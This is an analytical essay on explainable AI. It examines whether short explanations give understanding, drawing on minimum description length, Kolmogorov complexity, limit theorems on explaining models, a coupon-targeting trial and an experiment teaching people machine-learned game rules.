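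XAI researchers usually make the proposal without the philosophy. They want explanations to be short, so they measure their size. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications that introduced ways to score explanations by computer, without human participants, and sorted the scores into 41 groups. They call the demand for concise explanations parsimony and justify it on the grounds that people struggle with too much information. The group of scores that measure an explanation's size draws on 51 publications, and only two other groups draw on more.

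One can measure the conciseness of a decision tree by counting its questions, and of a written explanation by counting its words. Many other explanations give each input a weight showing its share in the output. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) lists three scores for explanations of this kind and notes that all three measure conciseness under different names. One is the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. Suppose the loan model has ten inputs. An explanation that gives income 90% of the weight and credit history the other 10% has a Gini index of 0.88, while one that gives each input 10% has an index of 0. The more unequal explanation is more concise because a reader can ignore eight of the ten inputs.

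If the loan model relies on all ten inputs equally, the explanation with the better score is false. Scores of this kind measure an explanation's brevity but not whether it still yields the answers, which the proposal also requires, so a one-word explanation would score very well. Dembinsky and colleagues list parsimony as only one of seven qualities, and they consider faithfulness the most critical for trust. They warn that such scores can't replace asking people whether an explanation helped them, that few scores come with a threshold for "good", and that a score is poor evidence about a method designed to do well on it.

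A written explanation can also be concise but hard to read. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026), which evaluates the explanations language models give when they classify images, uses separate scales for conciseness and comprehensibility. The first penalises filler and repetition, and the second penalises complexity.

### A rule and its exceptions

A fairer count includes the cases that a short rule gets wrong. Statisticians do this with a two-part code. They write down the rule, then list its exceptions, and add the two lengths:

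total length = length of the rule + length of its exceptions

The description length of something is the number of bits needed to write it down in a fixed language, where one bit is the answer to one yes/no question. Under the minimum description length principle, the best rule is the one with the smallest total description length. Wilkenfeld adopts this principle as his measure of how compressed a person's information is.

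Suppose a bank asks every applicant ten yes/no questions. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible sets of replies, and for each set the bank's policy is either to lend or to refuse. The simplest record of the policy is a table of all 1,024 decisions, which takes 1,024 bits. Now suppose a decision tree gives all 1,024 decisions correctly and can be written with 60 symbols from an alphabet of 32. Each symbol takes 5 bits, so the tree takes 300 bits. A rule of only eight symbols, or 40 bits, is right in most cases. Each exception to it takes another 10 bits, enough to identify one case among 1,024.

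| Description of the policy | Rule or tree (bits) | Exceptions (bits) | Total (bits) | Cases right without the list of exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of all answers | 0 | 1,024 | 1,024 | none |
| Exact tree | 300 | 0 | 300 | 100% |
| Short rule, 10 exceptions | 40 | 100 | 140 | 99.0% |
| Short rule, 26 exceptions | 40 | 260 | 300 | 97.5% |
| Short rule, 98 exceptions | 40 | 980 | 1,020 | 90.4% |

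The short rule has a smaller total than the tree when there are fewer than 26 exceptions. They tie at 26, and the tree is shorter beyond that. With 99 exceptions, the rule would be worse than the plain table.

The tie depends on how one encodes the exceptions. Listing them one by one at 10 bits each unnecessarily records their order. A code that leaves out the order would move the tie from 26 exceptions to more than 40, even though the rule and the bank's policy stay the same.

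The total length also doesn't measure how easy a solution is to understand. At the tie, the rule with its exceptions and the exact tree both take 300 bits, but a loan officer can learn the 40-bit rule in a minute and look up the exceptions when she needs them. With the tree, she has to work through 300 bits of connected questions. Queloz and Beckmann account for this difference by multiplying the length of the rule or tree by a weight, λ. Setting λ to 2 moves the tie to 52 exceptions, and setting it to one half moves it to 13. They suggest that a physicist looking for a law might reasonably set the weight high, and an ethnographer who cares about local detail might set it low. The measure therefore depends on a decision about how much simplicity matters, which can't be derived from the bit counts.

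The loan model shows another weakness of this measure, which is that a description can be short merely because one answer is very common. The rule "will repay" for everybody was wrong about 50 of the 1,000 old loans. Naming one loan in 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so the rule and its exceptions take a little over 500 bits, roughly half as many as a list of all the outcomes. A trained model that also makes 50 mistakes needs the same 500 bits for its exceptions, plus the bits needed to write down the model, so its total is larger than the trivial rule's. That result is reasonable, because the model is longer but no more accurate.

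In the bank's example, the description covers every possible case, but people usually have only some of the cases and want a rule that will also work for the rest. Wilkenfeld discusses a set of 22 measurements that roughly follow a simple curve, with some random error. A much more complicated curve fits them more closely, and recording it takes less space than recording the simple curve along with the error of each measurement. He concedes that, by his definition, the complicated curve gives a better understanding of these 22 measurements only. The simple curve is better for predicting the next measurement. This shows that the shortest description of old cases can be an inadequate explanation.

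### Parity and the choice of language

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. For example, a solution might take ten inputs, each 0 or 1, and output "yes" when an odd number of them are 1. This solution, which tests the parity of the inputs, can be described in one short English sentence, and a child who can count can apply it.

Now suppose the only language available is decision trees that test one input at a time. A tree of depth nine tests at most nine inputs before reaching a leaf, where it gives its answer, so at least one input remains untested. Changing that input always changes the right answer. Exactly half of the cases that reach each leaf therefore have an odd number of ones, and the leaf's answer is right for only half of them. Every tree of depth nine thus gets 512 of the 1,024 cases right, the same as always answering "yes". A tree that is always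 right must test all ten inputs on every path, which gives it 1,024 leaves, one for each entry in the table.

Parity is about as complicated as anything can be for a decision tree, but it is trivial to describe in English. It would be trivial for trees as well if they could include the question "Is the number of ones odd?" Shapiro's trees benefited from new terms in the same way. But if the definitions of new terms don't count towards a solution's length, anyone can make any solution short by inventing a word for it. For a reader who doesn't know the word, a fair count has to include its definition. Chess players needed little explanation of Shapiro's concepts, but somebody who had never played would need a lot.

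Kolmogorov complexity, an idea from mathematics, seems to remove this dependence on language. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. This length depends on the programming language, but any general programming language can simulate any other. The shortest program in one language is therefore longer than the shortest in another by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the two. This number is the same for every object, so it hardly matters for a very long one. Wilkenfeld relies on a similar point when he says that the choice of language makes little difference if the language is expressive enough and the data rich enough.

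He is right that the trees are not a general language, because they offer no way to define a new term, and a general language can define "odd" in a line. But explanations for people are short. A translator between languages could easily take thousands of bits, and the bank's exact tree is only 260 bits longer than the short rule. That difference could disappear or reverse in another language, and the theorem doesn't rule this out. Nobody knows what language a loan officer thinks in. Also, no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every object, so researchers have to use restricted codes, such as lists of rules and exceptions, in which the choice of language matters more.

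In *Compressing Graphs*, Morales Carbonell builds on Wilkenfeld's account and points out that any method that compresses without losing information must make some inputs longer, because there are not enough short descriptions for every input. This is why engineers use different methods for different kinds of data.

In logic, a more concise system can be harder to use. Textbooks usually give logic five connectives, such as "and", "or" and "not". In 1913 Henry Sheffer showed that a single one, meaning "not both", can replace them all, and Jean Nicod later found a single axiom for a system that uses only this connective. But "A or B" becomes "not both (not both A and A) and (not both B and B)", and longer statements soon become unreadable. The philosopher Paul Humphreys used this example in 1993 to argue against the view that more unified theories give more understanding.

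Queloz and Beckmann answer him with the two-part code. The single connective shortens the rules of the system but lengthens almost everything that people write with it, so the total goes up for anyone reasoning about ordinary matters. They add that the discovery that one connective is enough was a real advance for someone who studies logic itself. This is a good answer, but it means giving up on a single number, because the same axiom can help or hinder readers depending on what they want to do.

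### Shorthand and zip files

Even in a fixed language, some ways of shortening a description teach us nothing about its subject. Queloz and Beckmann open with the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of the planets for two decades. Johannes Kepler reduced the records to three laws. With these and a few numbers for each planet, such as the size of its orbit and how far the orbit departs from a circle, he could calculate where Venus would be on later nights. A stenographer could also have made Brahe's records much shorter by rewriting them in shorthand, but she would have learned nothing about the planets by doing so.

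Kepler's version is probably shorter than the stenographer's in the long run, because shorthand saves the same share of every page, while Kepler's laws cover each new year with almost nothing added except Brahe's small errors of measurement. Conciseness would therefore rank Kepler above the stenographer, as a defender of the proposal might point out, but it would also rank her above Brahe, though she knows no more about planets than he did. Requiring the compression to work on new data doesn't solve this problem. Her shorthand would shorten next year's records just as well, because they would use the same words and numerals, even though she could not predict the positions of Venus they will contain.

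The program that makes a zip file raises the same problem. It shrinks a text by finding recurring strings and frequent symbols, and nobody thinks it understands the text. Queloz and Beckmann agree, but they think such compression has something to do with understanding. They cite work by Delétang and colleagues, who used an ordinary file compressor to generate data. The output was noisy, but a compressor can do this only because it has picked up some real patterns. Queloz and Beckmann think people compress the same records by using very different patterns, Kepler those in the motion of the planets and the stenographer those in Brahe's notation. We should therefore ask where the patterns used in a compression are found.

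That seems to be the right question, but we can't answer it by measuring length. Two files of the same size may depend on quite different patterns, and someone has to ask for the position of Venus to find out which.

### A short program behind a large network

The most serious difficulty comes from machine learning. Some of the strongest programs for chess and Go are neural networks that learned by playing against themselves. The best known is AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017. It used no human games. The programmers supplied the rules and a training program, and the network started from random weights.

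Such a network seems incomprehensible. If it has, say, 20 million weights of 32 bits each, it takes up 640 million bits. But its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny, because the rules of the game, the training program and the seed for the random choices together determine every weight, as long as the computer does its arithmetic in the same order each time. If these fit into 80,000 bits, they are a description 8,000 times shorter than the list of weights, and they yield exactly the same moves. Taken literally, the proposal implies that the network makes excellent sense. Yet someone who had read the whole training program would have no idea why the network moves its rook in a given position.

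Thompson's table shows the same thing on a smaller scale. The rules of chess and four steps of working backwards determine every entry. A player who has read those steps knows a very short description of perfect play with a queen against a rook, but she can't play the ending any better, because to find a move from it she would have to work out the whole table.

In *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?* (2019), the neuroscientists Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording noted that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. They concluded that such networks are far easier to understand through the code that makes them than through their trained weights. They added that the brain's rules of learning and development may also be simpler than the adult brain they produce.

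Their example, a network that recognises objects, also depends on its training images, so a complete description of it has to include them and is no longer short. AlphaZero learns by self-play and needs no such data, which makes it the harder case for the proposal.

Lillicrap and Kording are surely right that the training code is worth understanding. Someone who understands it can explain why the network improves and make a sensible guess about what would happen with less training or a different reward. This short description helps explain where the solution came from, but it is nearly useless to a chess player who wants to learn what makes the network's moves good.

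### Compression that a person can use

Wilkenfeld has a reply to most of these cases. He claims only that compression brings understanding when it is mentally useful, which means a person must be able to unpack the short description in her own head. A computer can store a proof by recording which strings of symbols recur, but it would be astonishing if any person could rebuild a proof that way. He also says that someone who knows only which button starts an excellent prediction program hardly understands the subject, because the program does the unpacking. The same applies to anyone who owns AlphaZero's training code.

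This deals well with the zip file and the network, but less well with the stenographer, who can read her own shorthand without a machine and so recovers everything Brahe wrote about the planets from a thinner book. To deny that she understands the planets any better than he did, Wilkenfeld has to rely on his condition about useful information and say that the useful information in this context is where the planets will be or why they move as they do, none of which she can generate. That answer is correct, but it doesn't depend on how short her version is.

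One commentator suggested to Wilkenfeld that compression added nothing to usefulness, so he could simply define understanding as useful knowledge. Wilkenfeld answered that understanding has to generate something new. He thinks it would be odd to count a person who could draw one new consequence from a theory as equal to a person who could produce whole new proofs from it. If we care how much someone can derive from how little information, we care about compression. This is a fair defence of including length in a definition of understanding.

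Wilkenfeld hopes that his account will one day allow people to put numbers on understanding, though he calls this advantage speculative. The account is not much help in measuring understanding by counting, because the length that matters is that of a representation in a person's mind, which nobody can observe directly. The length of the text the person has read is a poor substitute, because two readers may store the same page very differently. One way to compare them is to test what each can work out from the page, but counting was supposed to replace such tests.

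### Showing and teaching what one knows

Queloz and Beckmann reverse the proposal. They hold that a person who understands something has a mental model of how its parts depend on one another, and that she doesn't need to store what this model lets her predict. They imagine someone who reports every hour whether it is raining. At first each day takes 24 symbols. When she discovers that a cold front always brings six hours of rain, she need only report when the rain began and anything unusual. An event to which her model gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits to record, so an event with a probability of one half takes 1 bit and a certain one takes none. Better predictions therefore shorten the record. Compression is a by-product of the model, or in their word its "shadow", but it can also arise in other ways.

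Queloz and Beckmann explain why people prefer very short explanations by describing four pressures on a mental model. The first is that it has to predict well, and the second is that it has to be easy to remember and manipulate in thought. These two pressures rule out enormous models, but they don't require anything as compact as Kepler's laws. The other two are social. People constantly have to decide which doctor or pilot to trust, usually without having seen much of that person's record, so they ask for an explanation or pose a "what if" question. An expert who can state her principles in a few words passes this test easily. People also need to learn from one another, and a few principles are much easier to teach than a thousand separate habits.

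If this is right, machine learning produces opaque solutions because developers usually train a network for predictive accuracy alone. The network doesn't have to win anyone's trust in conversation or teach a student, so nothing pushes it towards a form that people can follow. Queloz and Beckmann call the result "opaque understanding", though it is disputed whether such a network understands anything.

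Queloz and Beckmann's account is a hypothesis about why people came to value understanding, which they support with examples rather than experiments. Limits of memory and attention might explain more of the preference for conciseness than Queloz and Beckmann acknowledge, since even a scientist working alone would have reason to prefer three laws to twenty years of records. One could test the social part of the hypothesis by checking whether people who learn a task in order to teach it end up with simpler rules than people who learn it in order to perform it.

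They also reintroduce compression in their definition of understanding, which is deeper when the model is more compressed, more accurate and wider in scope. Anyone applying this definition would again have to choose a language for describing the model and decide how much weight to give simplicity.

Even so, their view gives conciseness a more modest role that it can probably fill. A short statement is easy to show and pass on, so it is reasonable to want one from an explanation. But it is weak evidence that the person giving it understands. A chess grandmaster may have an excellent sense of a position without being able to put it into words, and Queloz and Beckmann count this as understanding too. Conversely, a loan officer may recite the bank's 40-bit rule without seeing why it works. Queloz and Beckmann would check, among other things, whether her mistakes follow a pattern. An officer who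 understands the rule should go wrong mainly where its assumptions fail, such as with applicants who have seasonal incomes, while one who has only memorised it is likely to go wrong anywhere.

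## How much accuracy a short explanation gives up

The bank's 40-bit rule was much shorter than the exact tree, but it got some cases wrong. Mathematicians can prove that some error is unavoidable in short explanations. They can prove less about the size of the error, so researchers mostly have to measure it case by case.

### A shorter explanation is wrong somewhere

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats a model as a function that assigns an output to every possible input, and an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the model. Rao measures how simple each function is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. The central result, the "complexity gap theorem", is that an explanation significantly simpler than the model must give a different output from the model on at least one input.

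The proof is short:

1. Suppose that an explanation has a shorter program than any program for the model, but gives the same output as the model on every input.
2. Then the explanation and the model are the same function.
3. So the explanation's program also computes the model, which contradicts the supposition that every program for the model is longer.

The theorem is correct, but it mostly spells out the definition of Kolmogorov complexity. If the bank's policy had no exact description shorter than 300 bits, every shorter description would be wrong about at least one of the 1,024 possible sets of replies. One wrong set is an error of 0.1%, which few banks would care about, but the theorem applies equally to an explanation that is wrong half the time.

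For models that output a quantity, such as an interest rate, the proof must also show that the worst errors of short explanations can't get closer and closer to zero, as in 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. Rao's proof omits this step, but a lemma elsewhere in the paper rules out such a sequence. There are at most 2^(k+1) − 1 programs of up to *k* bits, so there are only finitely many short explanations. Each has a worst error above zero, so the smallest of these errors is also above zero.

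The theorem also doesn't apply to every short explanation of a large network. AlphaZero's training code, for example, is short but has no error in Rao's sense, because it determines every move.

### Inputs that never occur

Most users care more about the average error over the cases they meet than about the worst error. Rao claims that the average error is also above zero for every explanation simpler than the model, but this requires the extra assumption that every possible input has some chance of occurring.

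Suppose two of the bank's ten questions are "Are you under 25?" and "Have you had an account here for 30 years?" Nobody can truthfully answer yes to both, which rules out 256 of the 1,024 sets of replies. Suppose also that the bank's model follows the 40-bit rule on the other 768 sets but gives arbitrary outputs on the impossible ones. A trained network could easily do this, since its training data contained no such applicants. There are 2^256 ways to fill in the arbitrary outputs and fewer than 2^250 programs shorter than 250 bits, so at least 98% of these models have a Kolmogorov complexity of 250 bits or more. Yet the 40-bit rule matches the model for every applicant the bank will see, so its average error is zero.

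Rao's proof makes an error in handling inputs with zero probability. It replaces the model with a simpler one that agrees with it on all the inputs that occur. Rao then argues that the simpler model plus a list of corrections would be an impossibly short description of the original. But the corrections need bits too, about 256 in the example, so there is no contradiction. If there are finitely many inputs and each has a positive probability, the claim is true, though the average error could still be one case in a million.

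Leaving out impossible applicants improves an explanation, but applicants who seem impossible may just not have appeared locally yet. If the 256 sets were absent only from one town, a bank's short explanation might no longer match its model once the bank opened a branch elsewhere.

### Most functions have no good short explanation

Counting the possible functions and explanations shows how large the error must be for a typical function. Ten yes/no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers. A function assigns one of two outputs to each set, so there are 2^1024 possible functions, but there are fewer than 2^201 explanations of up to 200 bits.

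An explanation with at most 10% error differs from the function on no more than 102 sets of replies. The number of functions that close to a given explanation is the number of ways to choose up to 102 sets out of 1,024, which is at most about 2^480. So all the short explanations together come close to at most

2^201 × 2^480 = 2^681

functions. That is a fraction of 2^−343 of the total, or less than one in 10^103. Longer explanations don't help much at first. If we allow 500 bits, almost half the length of the full table, fewer than one function in eight trillion has an explanation within 10% error.

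Rao makes a stronger claim of this kind about functions whose outputs are random, but the argument works only for explanations of up to about 18% of the length of the function's output table. The claim is that for almost every such function with *n* yes/no inputs, any explanation of up to roughly 2^n − n bits is wrong on at least a quarter of the input combinations. For ten inputs, that would cover explanations of up to about 1,014 bits, nearly the whole 1,024-entry table. This can't be right, because an explanation could copy the first 600 entries and give the more common of the two answers for the remaining 424. That takes a little over 600 bits and makes at most 212 errors, or 21%.

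### Why a trained model can be different

A function picked at random is a poor example of a trained model, because a model that predicts well has learned some regularity in its data, and some regularities can be described briefly. If loan repayment followed no pattern, old loans would contain no information about new applicants, and no model could do better than guessing.

If the regularity has a short description, that description must also be fairly faithful to the model. Suppose a rule and a model are tested on the same cases, and each gives the right yes/no answer in 95% of them. They disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they disagree in at most 10% of cases. This level of agreement doesn't make the rule a good explanation, since predicting "will repay" for everybody also agrees with the loan model at least 90% of the time.

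Rao studies one kind of regularity, smoothness, which means that a small change in the inputs can change the output only slightly. One way to describe a smooth model is to divide the range of each input into, say, ten parts and record one output for each combination. Two inputs require 100 entries, but ten inputs require 10 billion. There may be much shorter descriptions. Rao also gives a lower limit on the error of short explanations for smooth models, but the limit can't hold for all of them, because a model that always outputs the same number is perfectly smooth and takes only a few bits to describe exactly.

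Real data are usually more regular than this. Rao notes that they seldom fill the whole space of possible inputs and tend to lie near a structure with fewer dimensions. If a borrower's ten inputs could all be predicted closely from her age and income, about 100 entries might be enough.

A smooth model is also easier to describe near a single input than across all inputs. In a small enough region its output barely changes, so one number can describe it. But if a bank tells an applicant only that it would refuse anyone almost exactly like her, she still doesn't know why it refused her.

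### A conflict between four aims

Some regularities are real but long. To answer questions about history, a chatbot needs a great many facts that no short rule generates. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a result about systems like this. They conclude that four conditions can't all hold together:

- the AI works in a complex environment
- it performs well
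- people can interpret the explanation of its behaviour
- the explanation is completely faithful

They measure performance by how many bits it takes to record the right output using the AI's own probabilities, so a good AI needs few. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can calculate the AI's output probabilities from it, as precisely as anyone wants. They don't try to define interpretability, but they assume that an explanation must at least be short, because people can read and remember only so much. Apart from small terms, their inequality is:

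bits to record the right output + bits in the explanation ≥ Kolmogorov complexity of the right output, given the input

The idea behind the proof is that anyone who has both items on the left can reconstruct the right output. The explanation gives her the AI's probabilities, which she can use to decode the record. So the two together describe the right output, and no description of that output can be shorter than its Kolmogorov complexity.

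Suppose somebody asks a chatbot for a page of an old telephone directory, and the page can't be described in fewer than 20,000 bits. A chatbot that has memorised the page gives it a probability close to 1, so recording the page using the chatbot's probabilities takes almost no extra bits. A completely faithful explanation of this output must therefore contain the page, which takes about 20,000 bits. A chatbot that hasn't memorised the page may have a much shorter explanation, but its answer will be wrong.

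Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up complete faithfulness in most applications and explaining only the parts of the AI's behaviour that matter. This seems right in the directory example, where "It has memorised the page" leaves out the names and numbers but is what most people would want to know.

The inequality is weaker than this conclusion implies, though. The Kolmogorov complexity of an output can't be much greater than the output's length. For a loan model that outputs yes or no, the right-hand side is at most a small constant, so the inequality puts no real limit on explanations. For a chatbot's 300-word reply, it never requires an explanation much longer than 300 words, a length people can read. It rules out readable explanations only when the correct outputs are very long, as images often are.

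A complete explanation of a language model would have to cover every possible prompt and would surely be enormous, but the inequality establishes only that it must be at least about as long as the explanation of any single output. Suzuki and Wang calculate how hard it would be to read a model's weights. A model with seven billion weights, small by 2026 standards, takes up 56 billion bits at eight bits per weight. Someone reading day and night at 238 words a minute would get through about 4 billion bits a year and need 14 years to finish. This rules out the list of weights as an explanation, but nobody has shown that the shortest faithful explanation is nearly as long.

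Their proof has other limits, most of which they acknowledge. It doesn't cover explanations that are almost faithful. It also sets no limit on how long a computer may take to unpack an explanation, so even a short one could take too long to be useful. They see little hope of calculating how complex a real environment is. They think human language is complex enough because computers wrote poor text until large language models arrived. If somebody found a short program that wrote equally well, the conflict would disappear.

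### A marketing policy in one sentence

Suzuki and Wang point out that people can have a complete and readable explanation if they accept a simpler system in place of the more accurate one. Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, measured what this would cost a shop that sends discount coupons to some of its customers. Zhang requires three things of a comprehensible policy:

- transparent: people can easily follow its logic
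- complete: the explanation is the policy itself, with nothing left out
- conversational: a sales assistant can state it in ordinary conversation

One of Zhang's example policies targets customers who live in Chicago and have bought nothing for thirty days. The policies join such clauses with "and", "or" or "exclusive or" (one or the other but not both), and can negate any of them. Each policy is limited to about five clauses because earlier research suggests that people struggle with more. Long lists of rules and large decision trees can be transparent and complete, but they are too long for anyone to recite.

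Each clause must also be understandable. For amounts of money, Zhang uses "zero", "low" and "high", where "high" means above the median among customers who spent anything. Without such a restriction, the firm could cheat with the single clause "if our network estimates that the coupon will pay for itself". This is the problem described earlier, that any solution can be made short by inventing a word for it.

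Fifty facts about each customer, with three possible clauses for each fact, allow 243 million three-clause sentences. Zhang's data contained about three times as many facts, and Zhang estimated that testing every three-clause sentence would take more than three weeks. A quicker method finds the most profitable single clause, then adds the best second clause to it, then the best third. It takes about a minute even for ten clauses, but it can miss the best sentence.

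The data came from a 2003 trial in which a retailer that sold mainly electronics mailed a coupon for $10 off to a random half of 176,961 customers. Zhang had about 150 facts about each customer's past purchases and looked at sales in December, when only 3.6% of the customers bought anything. The profit calculations assume a margin of 45% and postage of 37 cents. Zhang developed the policies on 80% of the customers and evaluated them on the rest. Because the retailer chose the recipients at random, Zhang could estimate a policy's profit by doubling the profit from the customers whom the retailer had treated as the policy would have.

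The best three-clause sentence selects two groups: customers who bought many items over the last two Christmases but did not spend much in spring, and customers who spent little during the previous year's holiday promotion.

| Policy | Expected profit per customer |
|---|---|
| Neural network trained to choose whom to mail | $3.03 |
| Best three-clause sentence | $2.80 |
| Causal Forest (many decision trees that estimate the coupon's effect on each customer) | $2.78 |
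| Lasso (a weighted sum of the more useful inputs) | $2.70 |
| Three-clause sentence fitted to the network's choices | $2.59 |
| Coupon for everyone | $2.42 |

The sentence earns 23 cents less than the network. Zhang calls this loss the cost of explanation and puts it at 7.5% of profit. That percentage makes the loss look small because much of the profit doesn't depend on careful targeting. The network earns 61 cents more than sending everyone a coupon, and using the sentence loses 23 of those 61 cents, or 38%. However, Zhang picked the network as the benchmark because it did best on the test customers, so luck may have inflated its lead a little. Zhang also reports that after three clauses, the sentence's profit is not significantly different from the network's.

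The sentence and the network each select about 18% of customers, but only 6.3% of customers are on both lists, so the sentence is not a summary of the network. Zhang emphasises that the two policies agree on 76% of customers, but two policies that each picked 18% at random would agree on about 70%, since both would leave most people out. If the shop kept the network and gave customers the sentence as its explanation, the explanation would be wrong about most of the people who received a coupon.

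To summarize the network, Zhang searched for the sentence whose profit came closest to the network's, customer by customer. That sentence earned only $2.59 when used as a policy. A sentence learned directly from the data doesn't inherit the network's mistakes, and if the search is exhaustive, no other sentence can earn more on the training data. The experiment somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the summarized network was trained on only half as much data as the direct method used.

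Zhang did not test whether customers understand the sentence. Some would probably ask how much counts as "high". The sentence also doesn't explain why a coupon works on these people. Zhang guesses that the first group is sensitive to prices around the holidays and that the second has forgotten about the shop or gone elsewhere, but using the sentence to decide who gets coupons would earn the same even if both guesses were wrong. So a customer can learn from it exactly why she got no coupon, but a marketing manager who wants to know why people respond to coupons would learn little.

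### Whether simple models have to be less accurate

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best-known critic of the idea that a model must give up accuracy to be interpretable. She holds that on many problems with tabular data, where each column has a clear meaning such as age or income, simple models lose little or no accuracy. If she is right, a bank or a court has no good reason to use an opaque model and then try to explain it.

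The two limit theorems concern how well a short explanation can match a given model, so they don't refute her proposal to replace the model. The counting argument doesn't refute it either, since repayment and shopping are far from random. We have to test simple models on real problems to find out whether they do as well.

Zhang's trial gives some support to Rudin's claim. A three-clause sentence did about as well as Causal Forest, a standard method in this field, so a firm that used Causal Forest would have lost nothing by switching. Rudin's claim also covers longer rule lists and decision trees, which Zhang excludes, and these might have recovered some of the 23 cents per customer. The trial found no significant difference between the sentence and the network, but this is weak evidence that they are equally good, because only about 1,300 customers in the test group bought anything, and a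 test of that size could easily miss a real difference of a few cents. If the 23-cent estimate is right, a shop with ten million customers would lose $2.3 million per campaign.

The trial also suggests why simple models can do well on such data. Buying is hard to predict, so very different policies can earn similar amounts, as the sentence and the network did with mostly different customers. When many policies are about equally good, it is more likely that one of them is simple. The loan example was different because a rule and a model that are both right 95% of the time have to agree on most cases. Zhang thinks the sentence did well because customers varied little in how they responded to the coupon, and expects flexible models to do better with more variation or enough data to detect complex patterns.

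Rudin's claim depends on having meaningful columns, which somebody has to create. Michie's trees for illegal chess positions, for example, became accurate only after he and Bain added the differences between coordinates. In Zhang's data, the useful columns, such as purchases at Christmas, already existed. An image is a grid of pixels, and no five-clause sentence about individual pixels will identify a cat. A simple model could work on images only if something else, today usually a neural network, first turned the pixels into features such as ears and whiskers.

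## Teaching people a game with machine-learned rules

Zhang's three-clause sentence is short enough to say aloud, but Zhang did not test what anyone could do after hearing it. In 2020, Ai and colleagues ran such a test with a simple game. A program learned rules for winning, and the experimenters showed them to some people but not others. One rule helped people play, one made no difference, and one made them play worse.

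### How the program learned its rules

The game was a disguised version of noughts and crosses. The program, MIPlain, uses inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples and had competed with Michie's trees. Its programmers supplied three building blocks: a list of the legal moves in any position, a test for a finished win, and a count of each player's pairs. A pair is a line with two of a player's marks and an empty third square.

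The programmers also supplied four templates for rules. One of them is "a move from position A to position B has property P if Q holds between A and B, and R holds of B". The program fills in the letters with building blocks. With "legal move" for Q and "finished win" for R, the template becomes the first rule, that a move wins at once if it is legal and completes a line. The program plays games to get its examples, taking positive ones from wins and negative ones from draws and losses. Among the rules that fit these examples, it prefers those that take less work to run. It learns to win in one move first, then in two, then in three, and it can reuse earlier rules in later ones.

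For positions that a player can win in two moves, it learned this rule:

*Make a move that leaves you with exactly two pairs and your opponent with none.*

Suppose X has the top left corner and the centre, O has the top middle square and the bottom right corner, and it is X's turn. If X takes the left square of the middle row, X has a pair in that row and another in the left column. O has no pair, so it can't win at once, and it can block only one of X's pairs. X wins on its next move.

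The rule for winning in three moves is harder to follow. The player makes exactly one pair, the opponent has to block it, and the player must then be able to win in two moves.

### The explanatory effect

Ai and colleagues measure whether rules help by comparing two groups of similar people on positions that are new to them:

explanatory effect = average accuracy with the rules − average accuracy without them

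If people who studied the rules chose the right move in 70% of positions, and people who studied only examples did so in 60%, the explanatory effect would be 10 percentage points. Rules are beneficial if the effect is above zero and harmful if it is below. Michie's idea of ultra-strong machine learning required only that people improve, so it included no term for harmful rules.

The first three trials used ordinary noughts and crosses, with students in London, pupils at a German middle school and workers on a website for paid tasks. None showed a consistent effect. Ai and colleagues think that the adults already knew the game too well to improve much and that the explanations overwhelmed the children.

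They then invented the Island Game, which has three islands with three territories each. Every territory has one or more resources. Players take turns claiming a territory, and the first to hold a whole island or three of the same resource wins. The islands correspond to the rows of a noughts and crosses board, and the resources to its columns and diagonals. Every position in one game has a counterpart in the other, though few people would notice this.

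Each participant first chose moves in 15 positions, five for each length of win. They then trained on nine positions, choosing between two moves in each. Everybody learned what a pair was and saw which move was right. One group also saw words and pictures, based on MIPlain's rules, that explained why the right move worked and what would go wrong after the other. Both groups then chose moves in rotated or reflected versions of the first 15 positions.

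### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues proposed two conditions that rules must meet if they are to help. They call the range between them the cognitive window.

The first condition limits the size of the rules. A rule consists of clauses, each of which is a single "if" statement. To write a clause, one chooses a template and fills its slots with terms. With *m* templates, *p* terms and at most *j* conditions in each clause, the number of possible rules with *n* clauses is about

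m^n × p^((1+j)n)

In the Island Game, *m* is 4, *p* is 2 and *j* is 2, so each clause has 4 × 2³ = 32 possible forms. Two clauses allow 1,024 rules, four allow about a million, and seven allow 34 billion. If *n* is the largest number of clauses that everyone in a group can take in, a rule with more than *n* clauses should do harm, because people will learn only part of it. This condition is a form of the conciseness proposal. Choosing among 32 forms takes 5 bits, so a limit of four clauses limits the description length to 20 bits.

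The second condition concerns how much work it takes to use a rule. To measure this, Ai and colleagues imagine a computer carrying out the rule and count the symbols in every statement it has to process. A noughts and crosses board takes 10 symbols, one for each square and one for the board. Finding a legal move takes 34 in their example, since the count includes the board before and after the move. They compare the rule's total with the total for solving the same position using only the legal moves and the test for a win, which is all that a beginner knows. If the rule's total is the same or higher, the rule should bring no benefit, however short it is.

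### Which rules helped

Ninety online workers took part. Ai and colleagues compared only the 58 whose first scores were near the average, 29 in each group, to exclude people who already played well or struggled with the website.

| Rule | Clauses | Less work than solving unaided? | Effect on the online workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win in one: complete an island or a set of three resources | 1 | No | No clear difference |
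| Win in two: make two pairs and leave the opponent none | 2 | Yes | Helped (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three: make one pair, let the opponent block it, then win in two | 7 | Yes | Harmed (p = 0.005) |

The first *p*-value means that a gap this large would occur less than 3% of the time if the rule had no effect. On wins in three, the two groups started at the same level, and the group with explanations then got worse. A second trial with students in Bamberg was too small to support a conclusion because it compared seven people with two.

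The pattern fits the cognitive window. The shortest rule added nothing to what people knew from the rules of the game, and the longest was too much to learn. But the evidence for the size limit is weaker than it looks. After the test, the experimenters asked some participants to describe the strategy behind six of their moves. From the descriptions of wins in three, they estimated the limit at two clauses for the online workers and four for the students. They then used these limits to explain why the seven-clause rule had done harm. People's trouble with that rule can't independently confirm limits that were estimated from it. Wins in three are also harder positions, and participants had only three of them to practise on.

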